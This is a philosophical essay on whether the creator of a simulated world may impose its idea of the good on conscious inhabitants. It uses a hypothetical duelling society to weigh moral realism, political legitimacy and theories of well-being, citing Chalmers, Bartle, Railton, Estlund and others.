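# Whether a Creator May Impose Its Idea of the Good on a Simulated Population

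## Simulated inhabitants, their creator and the ways a value can be imposed

A simulated world is an environment that a computer generates and runs under rules that somebody wrote. Its creator, or simulator, is the person or group who designs or runs it and can change those rules. Its inhabitants are the beings who exist only inside it, unlike players who visit a game world from outside. Suppose the inhabitants can think, feel and hold values of their own, and the creator has a different idea of what is good. The creator has the power to impose its idea, but whether it may do so is an ethical question that draws on several older disputes: whether anything is good independently of what people think of it, when one person may override another's choices for the other's own benefit (paternalism), and how a good God could permit evil.

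Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher David Chalmers and the game designer Richard Bartle. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers uses "virtual world" for any interactive computer-generated environment, and notes that people tend to reserve "simulation" for larger-scale worlds, like one we might be living in. He argues that a simulator would have some but not all of the properties of a traditional god. Bartle (2022), in *How to Be a God*, applies the word "god" more freely, to whoever controls the physics of a reality. By that definition, Bartle is himself a god, because he and Roy Trubshaw wrote MUD, an early virtual world. Neither account requires a creator to be good or wise.

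A simulated society may contain no conscious minds. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, thought simulations modelling tens of thousands of interacting minds were already feasible in rudimentary form. He gave about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds would become feasible, provided nothing halted technological progress over the next century.

### Why the inhabitants would count

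An individual has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. On most views, a dog has moral standing, unlike a cup. The creator's problem arises only if the simulated inhabitants have it too, because something without moral standing cannot be wronged. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) uses a series of trolley problems to argue for granting them moral standing.

Chalmers has polled people about a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver steers it into five "zombies", near-duplicates of human beings with no inner experience. Most would kill the zombies. This suggests that consciousness matters to moral standing, and perhaps that nothing has standing without it. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer held the narrower view that moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Chalmers rejects this view by imagining "Vulcans", who consciously perceive,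 think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He argues that killing a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work would be monstrous, so the capacity to suffer cannot be a requirement. He also holds that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the brain. If so, simulated humans have the same moral standing as ordinary ones, and it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one of us.

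That verdict will sound odd to anyone who thinks of the five as computer processes. Chalmers answers by supposing that we are the simulated ones and asking whether our simulators, in the next universe up, may kill five of us to save one of their own. He thinks they may not, and adds that having the power to do it would not make it right. Bartle argues along the same lines, but more rudely. He says that a designer who dismisses intelligent characters as mere software is himself a non-player character (the games industry's term for an inhabitant) of our own reality, so by the designer's own argument nobody need pay attention to his opinions.

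The reversal is a good argument against the idea that living a level down makes a person count for less. It cannot show that simulated beings are conscious, because we are the simulated beings in it and we already know that we are conscious. That part of the case rests on the claim about brain simulation. The trolley case also differs somewhat from the creator's problem. Killing five to save one sacrifices the inhabitants for somebody else, whereas a creator who imposes its idea of the good may be trying to benefit them. If the inhabitants have standing, their interests count, but that does not settle what those interests are or who gets to decide.

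Chalmers has since softened the claim that consciousness is necessary for moral standing. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he allows that one could reasonably credit zombies, or even trees, with partial standing, and he tentatively proposes conscious thought as the condition for standing equal to ours. Inhabitants who consciously think about how to live would qualify under either version of the claim.

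In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith finds the main arguments for simulated consciousness unconvincing and gives a 10% probability that conscious humanlike simulations are possible at all. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch deny that anything running on a conventional computer is conscious, a view Chalmers disputes in the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality, Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy*. As for what exists already, *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) treats the moral status of artificial agents as an open question, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as "for now, largely hypothetical". The question is therefore what a creator could legitimately do to conscious simulated inhabitants if they existed.

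### Laws of nature and laws of the land

Bartle distinguishes laws of nature, which need no enforcement because nobody can break them, from laws of the land, which people make and enforce, and which can be broken by anyone who accepts the risk. For example, a law of nature prevents anyone from driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France at the same moment, while the British rule about driving on the left is a law of the land. In a simulated world, the creator sets the laws of nature, and the inhabitants make the laws of the land within them.

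An experiment from May 2026 illustrates both on a small scale. The New York company Emergence AI placed ten AI agents in a simulated setting, in five parallel runs, where they could hold town meetings, use a currency and form governments, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* (2026). In the town that ran on the model Grok 4.1, the agents diligently passed laws that nobody obeyed, as heise online's *Research simulation* reports. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) reports 180 crimes there and the extinction of the population within four days. The agents running on GPT-5 Mini committed few crimes but neglected to eat and drink, and soon died. Agents could ignore a law and carry on, but they could not survive ignoring the need for food.

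A creator can also turn a rule that inhabitants could break into a natural law. In Bartle's example of democracy, a designer could give every adult inhabitant the vote and make elections physically impossible to corrupt, so that who is president would be a matter of natural law. Even inhabitants who like the rule would lose the ability to defy it in protest or repeal it if they change their minds.

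### The duelling world

Bartle discusses whether a creator's ethics carries over to a world unlike the creator's own, and remarks that people might treat murder less seriously if death were not permanent. This remark suggests an example that Bartle himself does not give.

In a hypothetical simulated world of 1,000 inhabitants, anyone who dies returns the next morning, healed, with the same body and the same memories. Bartle observes that a designer has to settle such details, because it is doubtful whether someone who came back with no memories would be the same person. Over the generations, the inhabitants have built a culture around duelling with real weapons. For 900 of them, duelling is among the best things in life, a test of nerve and skill that they talk about for years. The other 100 dread it. Death harms them less than it would harm us, but a sword through the chest still hurts,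 and Bartle points out that even during a short absence the dead may miss an event they had been looking forward to.

The creator thinks killing is wrong. It is considering a change to the world's physics that would make all weapons fail.

Much depends on whether the 100 can decline a challenge. If they can refuse without penalty, the creator would mostly be stopping willing people from fighting each other. If refusal brings disgrace, or if challengers attack regardless, the creator would also be protecting people from violence they never accepted.

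### Four channels

Imposing a value means making others live by it without their agreement. Disabling the weapons is only one way to do this. In a short statement republished by the University of Essex, Bartle mentions the possibilities of inserting ideas into the inhabitants' heads, changing their world, imposing our morals on them or letting them develop their own. The creator's options fall roughly into four types: changing the world's rules, altering the inhabitants' minds, intervening in particular events, and issuing commands or teaching.

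Disabling the weapons works through the rules. The duellists keep their opinion of duelling but can no longer act on it. They may not realise that anyone has made a decision, since from inside the world a change in physics could look like a puzzling discovery about steel. Every creator must also use this channel to some extent. Bartle argues that even a designer who never intervenes has influenced the inhabitants' ethics by choosing the kind of world in which those ethics developed. Whoever decided that death would last one night did much to make a duelling culture possible. Still, setting the conditions under which people will form their values is different from changing those conditions later because one dislikes the values they formed.

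The creator could instead leave the swords sharp and remove the inhabitants' taste for using them. The 900 would then have nothing to complain about afterwards. Bartle notes that a designer could hardwire any system of ethics into its characters, though he thinks this would turn them into automatons. He also mentions subtler methods, such as planting false memories or giving inhabitants a sense that lets them perceive right and wrong as directly as they feel hot and cold. Researchers already do something distantly similar with agents that nobody needs to regard as conscious. To study how morality evolves, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a prehistoric society of hunter-gatherers and gave the agents, which run on language models, different moral dispositions.

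The creator can also impose a value through particular events, without changing the physics or the inhabitants' minds. It might shatter one sword in mid-swing, or send a thunderstorm whenever two people draw their swords. Bartle's examples of supernatural intervention include a mountain floating in the sky and a rain of pigs. In the early days of his games, he and his fellow administrators punished players whose behaviour they disliked by hitting their characters with a spell called Finger of Death. Shattering a sword stops one duel, while a storm that follows every duel may also prevent the next one once people notice the pattern. If the storms come so reliably that everyone plans around them, they become hard to distinguish from a law of nature, so the difference between events and rules is one of degree.

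Finally, the creator can speak to the inhabitants directly. Bartle describes four ways to deliver a moral message. The creator could appear at regular intervals to restate the rules. It could appear once and make sure that someone recorded its exact words. It could stay for an extended period and leave the inhabitants to write down what they remembered. Or it could introduce some ideas and let later generations argue over them. Bartle recommends regular appearances because they make it harder for somebody to invent a god and pass off an unhelpful message as divine. He also warns that explicit instruction of any kind may lead inhabitants to behave well out of fear of retribution rather than their own righteousness.

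The 900 can disobey a command against duelling, as they could a law of the land. Whether the command is an imposition seems to depend on the power of whoever gives it. A visitor who argues against duelling and accepts a refusal has imposed nothing. The same argument is much closer to a threat when it comes from a being who also decides whether the dead come back.

### Good for whom, and by what right

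The creator's belief that killing is wrong could rest on either of two judgements. It might think that duelling is bad for the people who do it, making their lives go worse whether or not they notice. Or it might think that killing makes the world worse, even if no one living there is any worse off. Chalmers uses "well-being" roughly in the first sense, for what is good or bad *for* a being. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

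Both judgements support disabling the weapons, but different evidence bears on each. If the creator disarms the 900 for their own benefit, it is acting paternalistically, and proof that duelling enriches their lives would count directly against its decision. That proof might not matter at all to a creator that disarms them because killing makes the world worse.

The other 100 inhabitants dread duelling. If working weapons benefit each person who prizes duelling by an amount *p* and harm each person who dreads it by an amount *d*, disarming everyone leaves the inhabitants better off in total only if 100*d* is greater than 900*p*, which means *d* must be more than nine times *p*. This assumes that someone can measure the benefit and the harm on one scale and that adding them up is the right procedure. Even if both assumptions hold and the creator does the sum correctly, deciding well does not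 give it legitimacy, or the right to decide, just as doing an excellent job of reorganising a neighbour's finances does not give a person the right to break into the neighbour's house to do it.

Bartle applies this point to creators in political terms. By his definition, a government that lacks the consent of the governed is a tyranny. Inhabitants never consent to their physics, because they could not do so before they existed, and once they exist the physics is part of what they are. He concludes that the gods of a reality "may be popular, but they're still tyrants." He also thinks that a creator cannot abdicate. The administrators of LambdaMOO, an online social world, handed power to its players in December 1992 and took it back by fiat in May 1996. Bartle takes their ability to do so as proof that they had never really given it up.

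The argument seems to prove too much. If a creator is a tyrant just for setting the strength of gravity, the word no longer distinguishes setting gravity from banning duels. Also, consulting the inhabitants is impossible only at the beginning. When the creator of the duelling world considers making the weapons fail, it could consult 1,000 people, 900 of whom would presumably tell it not to.

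## The view that what is good is the same for creator and inhabitants

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, living in a different world does not by itself give the inhabitants a different morality, and the creator may know something that they do not. People have been wrong about whether the earth moves, and they might be wrong in much the same way about whether it is acceptable to stab a neighbour for sport. A creator could therefore hear objections from 900 duellists and still think that all of them were mistaken.

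The case has three steps:

1. Some things are good or bad no matter who is judging.
2. The creator can find out what at least some of them are.
3. So when the creator acts on this knowledge, it imposes a truth on the inhabitants and not a taste.

The view is appealing because it distinguishes imposing a truth about what is good from imposing a taste. A creator would be a bully if it made blue clothing impossible because it disliked blue, but it seems more justified in making torture impossible, even if the torturers objected just as strongly.

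### Telling a truth from a taste

The philosopher David Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, offers three tests for whether a subject is objective, meaning that its truths do not depend on what we think or feel about them. One uses a joke about a child who is glad to hate spinach, because a child who liked it would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for this child, is that the child dislikes it. Someone might also be glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century, because they would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch finds nothing funny in that remark, which makes as much sense as being glad not to have grown up in the Middle Ages and believed that the sun goes round the earth.

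Another test is what an argument feels like from the inside. To Enoch, arguing about abortion feels like arguing about the causes of global warming, not like arguing about whether milk chocolate is better than dark. The last test is whether a claim would still be true if our beliefs and practices had been different. Top hats would be in fashion if everyone wore them and thought they were cool, whereas smoking would cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks gender discrimination would likewise be wrong even in a society that approved of it.

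A creator could run these tests on its own convictions before acting on them. Suppose it is glad not to have grown up in the duelling world. If its reason is that it would have enjoyed swordplay, and swordplay is vulgar, it is reasoning like the child with the spinach. If its reason is that it would have learned to hurt people for fun, it is at least making a moral claim. But a duellist might be just as glad not to have grown up among people who never find out whether they are brave, and that passes the test too. Enoch thinks many religious beliefs also pass, and they cannot all be true. On his account, the tests show that people who make moral claims aim to state objective truths, but not that there are any. He does think that the appearance of objectivity puts the burden of proof on those who deny it, and that moral disagreement alone does not meet that burden.

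It is harder to explain how the creator could know a moral truth, because nobody can see or measure wrongness. Enoch answers that nobody establishes mathematics by observation either, yet we do not usually doubt mathematical knowledge. In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argue that some moral claims are conceptual truths, meaning that they are true because of the concepts they contain. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you and that it is wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure. On their view, someone who rejects many of these claims is not thinking about morality.

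If basic moral truths are conceptual truths, the creator would only need to understand its own moral concepts to know them. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that this view makes moral error theorists, who think that all moral claims are false, conceptually deficient, and argue that they are not. The realist can probably concede this point, because most people are more certain that torture for convenience is wrong than they are of any theory about how they know it, and the creator could be in the same position.

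Enoch has also argued that people should handle a dispute differently when a truth is at stake. According to a review of his book *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people should settle a conflict of mere preferences impartially. Two people who want to eat at different restaurants, for example, should toss a coin or take turns. In a moral conflict, they may stand their ground. If the creator merely disliked killing, its preference would have no special claim to prevail over those of 900 duellists. If killing is wrong, the creator need not compromise with them by, for example, disabling the weapons only on alternate days.

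Between equals, however, standing one's ground usually means continuing to argue or refusing to take part. It does not include changing how steel behaves in the other person's hand. The review also notes an exception when one's own ignorance is quite likely the source of the conflict. A creator that has never lived in a world where the dead come back should consider whether this exception applies to it.

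### Bartle's dilemma

Bartle gives a general reason for this worry. He thinks a designer's ethics ultimately come from how the designer's own reality works, so any ethics the designer builds into a new world, on purpose or by accident, will be shaped by the old one. But the new world may work quite differently. If its stones could feel pain, for instance, its inhabitants would reach different conclusions about how to treat stones. Bartle asks whether it would still make sense to hold the inhabitants to our ethics, and he sees problems with either answer.

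If ethics carries over from the creator's world to the created one, or is "transitive", as Bartle puts it, then it seems unethical to build a world so different that ethics founded on our reality does not apply there. The creator of the duelling world would have acted wrongly before the first duel, when it decided that death would last one night. Bartle adds that, by the same reasoning, if our own reality sits inside a larger one, our ethics would have to match that reality's ethics, and so on through however many levels there are.

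If instead ethics does not carry over to the inhabitants, the creator cannot learn from its own moral convictions how the duellists should live, and it needs some other basis for its decision. Bartle wonders whether designers would need a system of meta-ethics to direct their choice of ethics, but he does not supply one.

He does report a proposal that might help, from the ethicist Margaret Somerville. She holds that ethics starts from a presumption in favour of the natural, so overriding nature is justified only if the intervention removes more harm than it causes. Cleaning up dirty drinking water easily meets this test. But in a simulated world, sharp swords and returning corpses are as natural to the duellists as rain is to us, so the presumption favours leaving the swords alone, yet it would be odd for the creator to treat a natural order it designed as an authority.

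### One principle, two verdicts

The realist can escape the dilemma by holding that ethical principles carry over from creator to inhabitants but specific verdicts may not. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at around 70°C on the summit of Everest because the air pressure differs, but the same physical law applies in both places. Universal ethical principles could likewise give different verdicts in different conditions.

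The principle "do not cause serious loss" rules out killing in our world, where someone killed at 30 might lose another 50 years and everything they would have done in them. The same principle may permit a duel in a world where a duellist killed at noon loses only an afternoon and an evening. "Killing is wrong" is therefore a local rule, and the principle behind it can hold in the duelling world even if the rule does not. So a creator does nothing wrong just by building a world where one of its own rules does not apply, just as it would wrong nobody by building a world without water, where the rule against drowning people would not apply. The principle also gives the creator a basis for deciding what to permit.

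Cuneo and Shafer-Landau come close to describing the duelling world in a footnote. They restrict their fixed points to "beings like us, in worlds like ours". Beings like us are, among other things, mortal, capable of friendship and pain, and not subject to daily bouts of complete amnesia. Worlds like ours have roughly our laws of nature, and people in them do not pop in and out of existence at random. One fixed point is that recreational slaughter is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, even if something else outweighs that reason. In the footnote, they imagine people who regenerate shortly after being killed, and allow that killing them might not be even *pro tanto* wrong. They doubt that recreational slaughter could be blameless anywhere, but they keep the restriction to be safe.

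The duellists are not mortal in the usual way, but they are otherwise mostly like us, so most of the list should still apply to them. Someone who challenges a neighbour for the pleasure of humiliating him does wrong in either world. So does someone who attacks one of the 100 after being refused, because the victim did not agree to the pain, fear and lost day. A realist creator could object to both acts without objecting to two friends who fight at dawn and meet for breakfast the next morning.

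Under realism, the creator therefore has less to impose than it probably expected, because its conviction about killing was a conclusion about a world where death is permanent. The principle also applies to the creator's own conduct, since taking duelling away from 900 people who count it among the best things in their lives looks like causing a serious loss. Bartle's candidate for a shared morality supports the same conclusion. He thinks that even the inhabitants of a very strange world would arrive at something like the Golden Rule, and that the rule works best when applied to preferences, so that you should take other people's preferences into account because you would want them to take yours into account.

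To use this escape, the creator must tell its principles apart from its local rules. This is difficult because a rule with no known exceptions looks just like a principle to those who live by it. Even Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, who have studied the question closely, are unsure whether there are exceptions to their list in any possible world. Another realist might argue that duelling is wrong everywhere because trying to kill a person shows contempt for them, even if they are alive again the next morning. Realism implies that one of these realists is right, but does not settle which.

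### Whether an advanced creator would be a good one

The argument works only if the creator gets such questions right. In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, the philosopher Stefano Gualeni (2021) gives a reason to expect this. His posthuman morality hypothesis is that a technologically advanced civilisation is also likely to be morally advanced. On this view, a civilisation that understood simulation technology well, and had had time to reflect and legislate on its use, would consider it a basic duty to respect the autonomy and integrity of any being capable of expressing interests of its own, whatever that being was made of.

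Gualeni reaches this conclusion by extrapolating from current tendencies. He points to a growing academic literature on what we owe to artificial beings, including Erica Neely's proposal to base moral standing on interests such as preserving one's autonomy and bodily integrity. He also compares the hypothesis to perfect being theology, which derives God's other qualities from the premise that God is perfect. Nick Bostrom, whose simulation argument Gualeni builds on, was less hopeful. He considered the possibility that every advanced civilisation would prohibit simulations of its ancestors because of the suffering involved, but replied that it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral.

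A few academic papers are weak evidence of what a whole civilisation will do, especially one that can build worlds. Current tendencies also include factory farming, which Gualeni notes people now defend with the same sort of utilitarian reasoning that might excuse a creator for letting its inhabitants suffer. He does not treat this as a problem for the hypothesis, but it seems to be one, since our civilisation keeps billions of chickens in sheds even though it is advanced enough to sequence their genome. A creator also need not be a civilisation, since two people made Bartle's MUD.

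If we knew that we lived in a simulation, the suffering in our world would be a natural test. A world this cruel is roughly what we would expect from clever creators who were not especially kind. Gualeni asks what our suffering would imply about our simulators, but he assumes the hypothesis and sets aside evil or deranged creators as philosophically uninteresting. That leaves good creators who were running their first simulation with morally relevant inhabitants, who expected to learn something that would justify the suffering, or who forgot that the simulation was on. With that assumption, no amount of suffering could count against the hypothesis.

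Realists need not share Gualeni's optimism. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe a moral order that we did not make and that gives everyone sound reasons to follow it, but they add that many people have ignored or repudiated it. If they are right, an advanced civilisation could discover this order, but it may never look for it, or may look and not care about what it finds.

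Even if Gualeni is right, his hypothesis does little to help the creator. The mature morality he describes consists largely of respect for others' autonomy and integrity. A creator with those values would worry about the 100 inhabitants who dread the sword, but it would be slow to overrule the other 900 about how they spend their mornings.

### What very different civilisations might agree on

A creator could also try to show that its verdicts are not peculiar to its own world. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) argues that civilisations with no shared history would agree on the answers to certain moral questions, if the questions took a particular form. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people who must meet in Paris but cannot communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects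 the other to pick the most obvious place and time.

Critch turns this into a procedure for moral questions. The Schelling version of a question, such as "is stealing good or bad?", is which answer would be most common in a population if each member answered separately and everyone knew that they were all trying to give the most common answer. Critch then lets the population include every kind of plausible intelligent civilisation. There is a short, general argument that norms against stealing help a civilisation to function, since plans fail if nobody can rely on keeping the resources they need. An argument that stealing is good needs a contrived setting. Intelligent beings would notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they would converge on "bad".

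This is a prediction about answers, which Critch distinguishes from a claim about what is good. It does not assume moral realism, though Critch thinks the result is arguably a limited form of it. A civilisation could recognise "stealing is bad" as the shared answer and still steal. The obvious answer can also be misleading. In one of Critch's examples, 10% of the population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20% answers "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answers "good" for a reason that is hard to follow. Although 80% favour "good", someone who could follow only the simple reasons might guess "bad".

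Critch also expects convergence on "killing is bad", but this may not support the creator of the duelling world. The prediction is based on which norms help civilisations survive and grow, and where the dead return, a killing loses the community only half a day's work. One reader raised a similar difficulty in the comments under the essay. This reader routinely terminates AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources, and suggested that a civilisation of such agents might see nothing wrong with stealing, or never think about it. Critch questioned whether a program under that much outside control counts as a separate agent at all. That reply may work for the coding agents, but it doesn't apply to the duellists, who are as separate from one another as we are.

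What helps a society grow can also differ from what is right. Bartle describes a tribal society that keeps women at home to have babies, and so outgrows and conquers its more liberal neighbours. Critch would reply that a norm must also work between groups, and between groups of groups, and that conquest does not. This reply addresses the conquest better than the treatment of the women.

Critch also expects civilisations to agree that it is bad to destroy another culture, that consent and bargaining are better than unilateral seizure, and that it is bad to make another civilisation abandon its local values under threat of lethal force. These points should make a creator uneasy, because if it appeals to agreement among civilisations about killing, it can hardly ignore their agreement here.

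### Being right and being in charge

Suppose duelling is wrong even where death lasts one night, and the creator knows it. The three steps still do not include the claim that the creator *may* act on this knowledge. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy.

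In a Cato Unbound exchange (2006), Estlund considers the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under this principle, we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is true. He adds that if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. The same worry applies to a creator, which has enough power over the inhabitants that only it would have to decide whether its idea of the good is correct.

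Estlund grants that there are moral truths and that some people know them better than others, but he claims that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, so a would-be tyrant's objection carries no weight, but many mistaken views still qualify. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to coerce atheists on Catholic grounds even if the pope had a direct line to God. The duellists could be wrong about duelling and still be entitled to a justification they could accept.

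In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer, when it is true, than "because there are more of us". A realist could say the same to the 900. Estlund himself has described why the idea is attractive. If some people know what everyone ought to do, that seems a strong reason to give them the power to make sure it happens.

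A better reply for the realist is to agree with Estlund. His principle about justification is itself a moral claim that he presents as true, so a realist can hold that it applies to creator and inhabitants alike. Enoch leaves room for this when he distinguishes believing in objective morality from deciding what to do about it. Telling people who are objectively mistaken that they are wrong and overruling them may hardly ever be the right response, and if intolerance is wrong, its wrongness could be as objective as anything else. The realist can therefore keep realism, but must give up the idea that it entitles the creator to disarm anybody.

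A realist who wants to keep that entitlement could say that the creator claims no authority over the inhabitants and needs none, just as a passer-by needs none to grab an attacker's arm. This seems right when inhabitants are attacked against their will, and an attacker's objection that comes from a desire to overpower people is the kind Estlund disqualifies. The argument does not extend to two willing duellists, because neither wants to be rescued. The creator could dismiss their objection only by counting anyone who approves of duelling as vicious, and then only points of view that agreed with the creator would qualify.

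## The view that what is good for the inhabitants depends on the inhabitants

A creator might give up any claim to authority over the duellists and still think that disarming them would benefit them. It could believe that a life without stabbing is better for anybody, so the 900 would be better off once their swords stopped working, even if they complained for the rest of their lives. Many philosophers doubt that anything can be good for a person regardless of what that person is like.

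Peter Railton gave this doubt its best-known form in *Facts and Values* (1986). He claimed that whatever is valuable for a person in itself, not just as a means, must be connected to what that person would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo explains the claim's appeal in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* with an imaginary woman called Ann. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative, and her religion only shames her. The job may still pay her rent, but anyone who insisted that all three were good for her in themselves, because work, family and religion are good for most people, would be ignoring her own experience of them.

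Suppose a creator values silence above everything else and builds a world where nobody can make a noise. The inhabitants live with silence for years and come to understand everything the creator admires about it, but it still doesn't appeal to them. If Railton is right, silence is not good for them. Railton's requirement covers only what is good *for* someone, so the creator may still think that a quiet world is a better world, but it can no longer claim that the silence benefits the inhabitants.

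### What a better-informed person would want

The condition about being rational and aware matters because people often want things that are bad for them. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. What is good for Lonnie is roughly what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself now. For example, Lonnie would benefit from more information, which Lonnie-Plus does not need.

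Railton adds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. Lonnie-Plus is just well placed to notice those facts. What is good for a person can therefore depend on what the person is like without depending on the person's opinion of it.

This view is compatible with moral realism. Railton, a moral realist, thinks that moral properties are objective but relational, and that no single kind of life is likely to suit everyone. Duelling could therefore be good for the duellists and bad for their creator, without either being mistaken.

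Railton also accepts the awkward consequence that some people may need rather unappetising things to flourish. He would rather criticise such things as immoral or philistine than insist that they could never be good for anybody. A creator who followed him could still call duelling cruel, but it could not infer from its own distaste that duelling was bad for the people who loved it.

Philosophers disagree about how closely a person's good must be connected to that person. On one strict view, which Fanciullo takes from Dale Dorsey, something is good for you only if you value that very thing. Fanciullo objects that babies and dogs do not value anything in this sense, yet health is surely good for a baby. He proposes a weaker requirement, that having the thing must involve some positive feeling. If a creator imposed peace on a duellist who did not value it, the strict view would imply that peace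 was not good for him. On Fanciullo's view, peace might still be good for him if he had come to enjoy meals with his former enemies.

Alexander Sarch (2010) rejects an even weaker form of the requirement, that something can be good in itself for a person only if they are *capable* of caring about it. He examines five arguments for it by the philosopher Connie Rosati and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, the silence-loving creator is not yet refuted, but it still has to explain how the silence benefits its inhabitants, and it is hard to see what explanation it could give.

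### Pleasure, desire and lists in the duelling world

The three main theories of well-being each have something different to say about disabling the weapons.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists of pleasure. The 900 would lose the excitement of the fight and the pleasure of talking about it for years afterwards, though they would be spared some pain. Since they count duelling among the best things in their lives, they would probably lose more than they gained. The 100 would gain relief from dread, and from pain too if challengers sometimes attack them. But under hedonism, the duellists' loss is easy to make up for. If the creator invented a harmless sport that was just as thrilling, the 900 would be no worse off. It could even fake the duels, so that a sword seemed to go in and both fighters felt what they would have felt in a real duel.

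On the desire theory, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. The 900 want real duels with real weapons, and a convincing fake would leave that desire unsatisfied even if nobody ever found out. This theory gives the duellists the best protection against a creator who offers substitutes, although a desire that the creator had designed might deserve less weight. How much disarmament benefits the 100 depends on what they want. If they only want to be left alone, a reliable right to refuse would give them that, and disabling everyone's swords would add little. If they want nobody to duel, the simplest desire theory implies that they benefit even when disarmament prevents duels they would never have heard about.

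Fanciullo thinks that the simplest theory counts too many desires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, of a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man does not like music or enjoy flipping switches, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Turning one on does not seem to benefit him, so Fanciullo would count only desires that involve some feeling of attraction. Similarly, some of the 100 may accept challenges because custom expects it, and a creator who inferred their interests from how often they drew swords would record them as satisfied even if fighting did not attract them.

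Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Fanciullo's typical list contains life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, rational activity, religion and happiness. Duelling appears to provide a good deal of play, and perhaps friendship between old rivals. Someone killed at noon once a month loses only about 12 half-days of life a year, or less than 2% of their waking time, and most people would spend more time than that on a hobby. Disarmament would give the 100 more happiness, and some more life if they had been getting killed.

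A list is the most tempting theory for a creator, because it can put its own values on the list. It might add safety, and then tell the 900 that they are better off safe and bored. Railton's requirement rules this out if safety gives them nothing that they enjoy. But some lists meet the requirement. Fanciullo notes that Guy Fletcher's does. It includes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, all of which involve the person's own attitudes. The creator could best appeal to virtue, by arguing that peaceable people are more virtuous than violent ones. But disabling people's swords only makes their violence less successful, without making them more peaceable.

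So disarmament benefits the 100 under all three theories, though only slightly where they can already refuse. It probably harms the 900 to some extent under all three unless the creator finds an adequate substitute, and the theories disagree mostly about what would count as one. A creator would therefore struggle to justify disarming the 900 for their own benefit under any of the theories. Even under hedonism, it would have to provide something, such as a new sport, that they enjoyed enough to make up for what they lost.

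### Who the world is for

A creator's idea of the good may also fail the inhabitants because the creator had someone else's good in mind. Bartle observes that a designer who deliberately creates a reality creates it for someone, and he distinguishes four kinds of beneficiary: the designer (personal), other people in the designer's own reality (social), the beings who will live in the new world (divine), and whatever gods rule the designer's reality (spiritual). He then gives examples of each kind for eight purposes a world might have.

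A world built for learning could serve its designer, other people in the designer's reality, its inhabitants, or the designer's own creator. Bartle's students build virtual worlds as projects to learn how to make them. Arden, a virtual world designed for testing economic theories, was meant to benefit people outside it. The Yoruba god Olodumare breathed life into the first people so that they could improve their character. The short-lived online game *The Bible Online* seems to have been intended partly to honour the creator of our own reality. Bartle thinks most designers of virtual worlds work for themselves or for other people, since today's computer-controlled characters are not clever enough to use what a designer might offer them.

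The creator of the duelling world could disable the weapons for the sake of any of these beneficiaries. It might be tired of watching people bleed, have received complaints from an audience at home, or fear that its own god disapproves of killing. In each case, it might announce that it had made the world better. The 100 could still benefit, just as a baker who only wants money still provides bread. But a baker has to make good bread to keep customers, and the creator is not under that pressure because the inhabitants cannot leave.

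A world made for its inhabitants is not necessarily good for them. Bartle's example is the Babylonian god Marduk, who seems to have made human beings to do the work so that he and the other gods could live in ease. Bartle classes this as a world created for its inhabitants, but he puts "for" in quotation marks because nobody expected humans to benefit from it.

### Adding up lives

A creator who sincerely cares about its inhabitants can still harm most of them if it tries to raise their total welfare. Suppose someone could score how well each life goes for the person living it, with 0 for a life that is no better for them than no life at all. The 900 duellists score 60 each and the 100 who dread duelling score 20 each, for a total of 56,000. When the creator disables the weapons, the 900 fall to 55, because they miss duelling but find other things to do, and the 100 rise to 70. The total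 rises by 500 to 56,500, although nine in ten lives have got worse.

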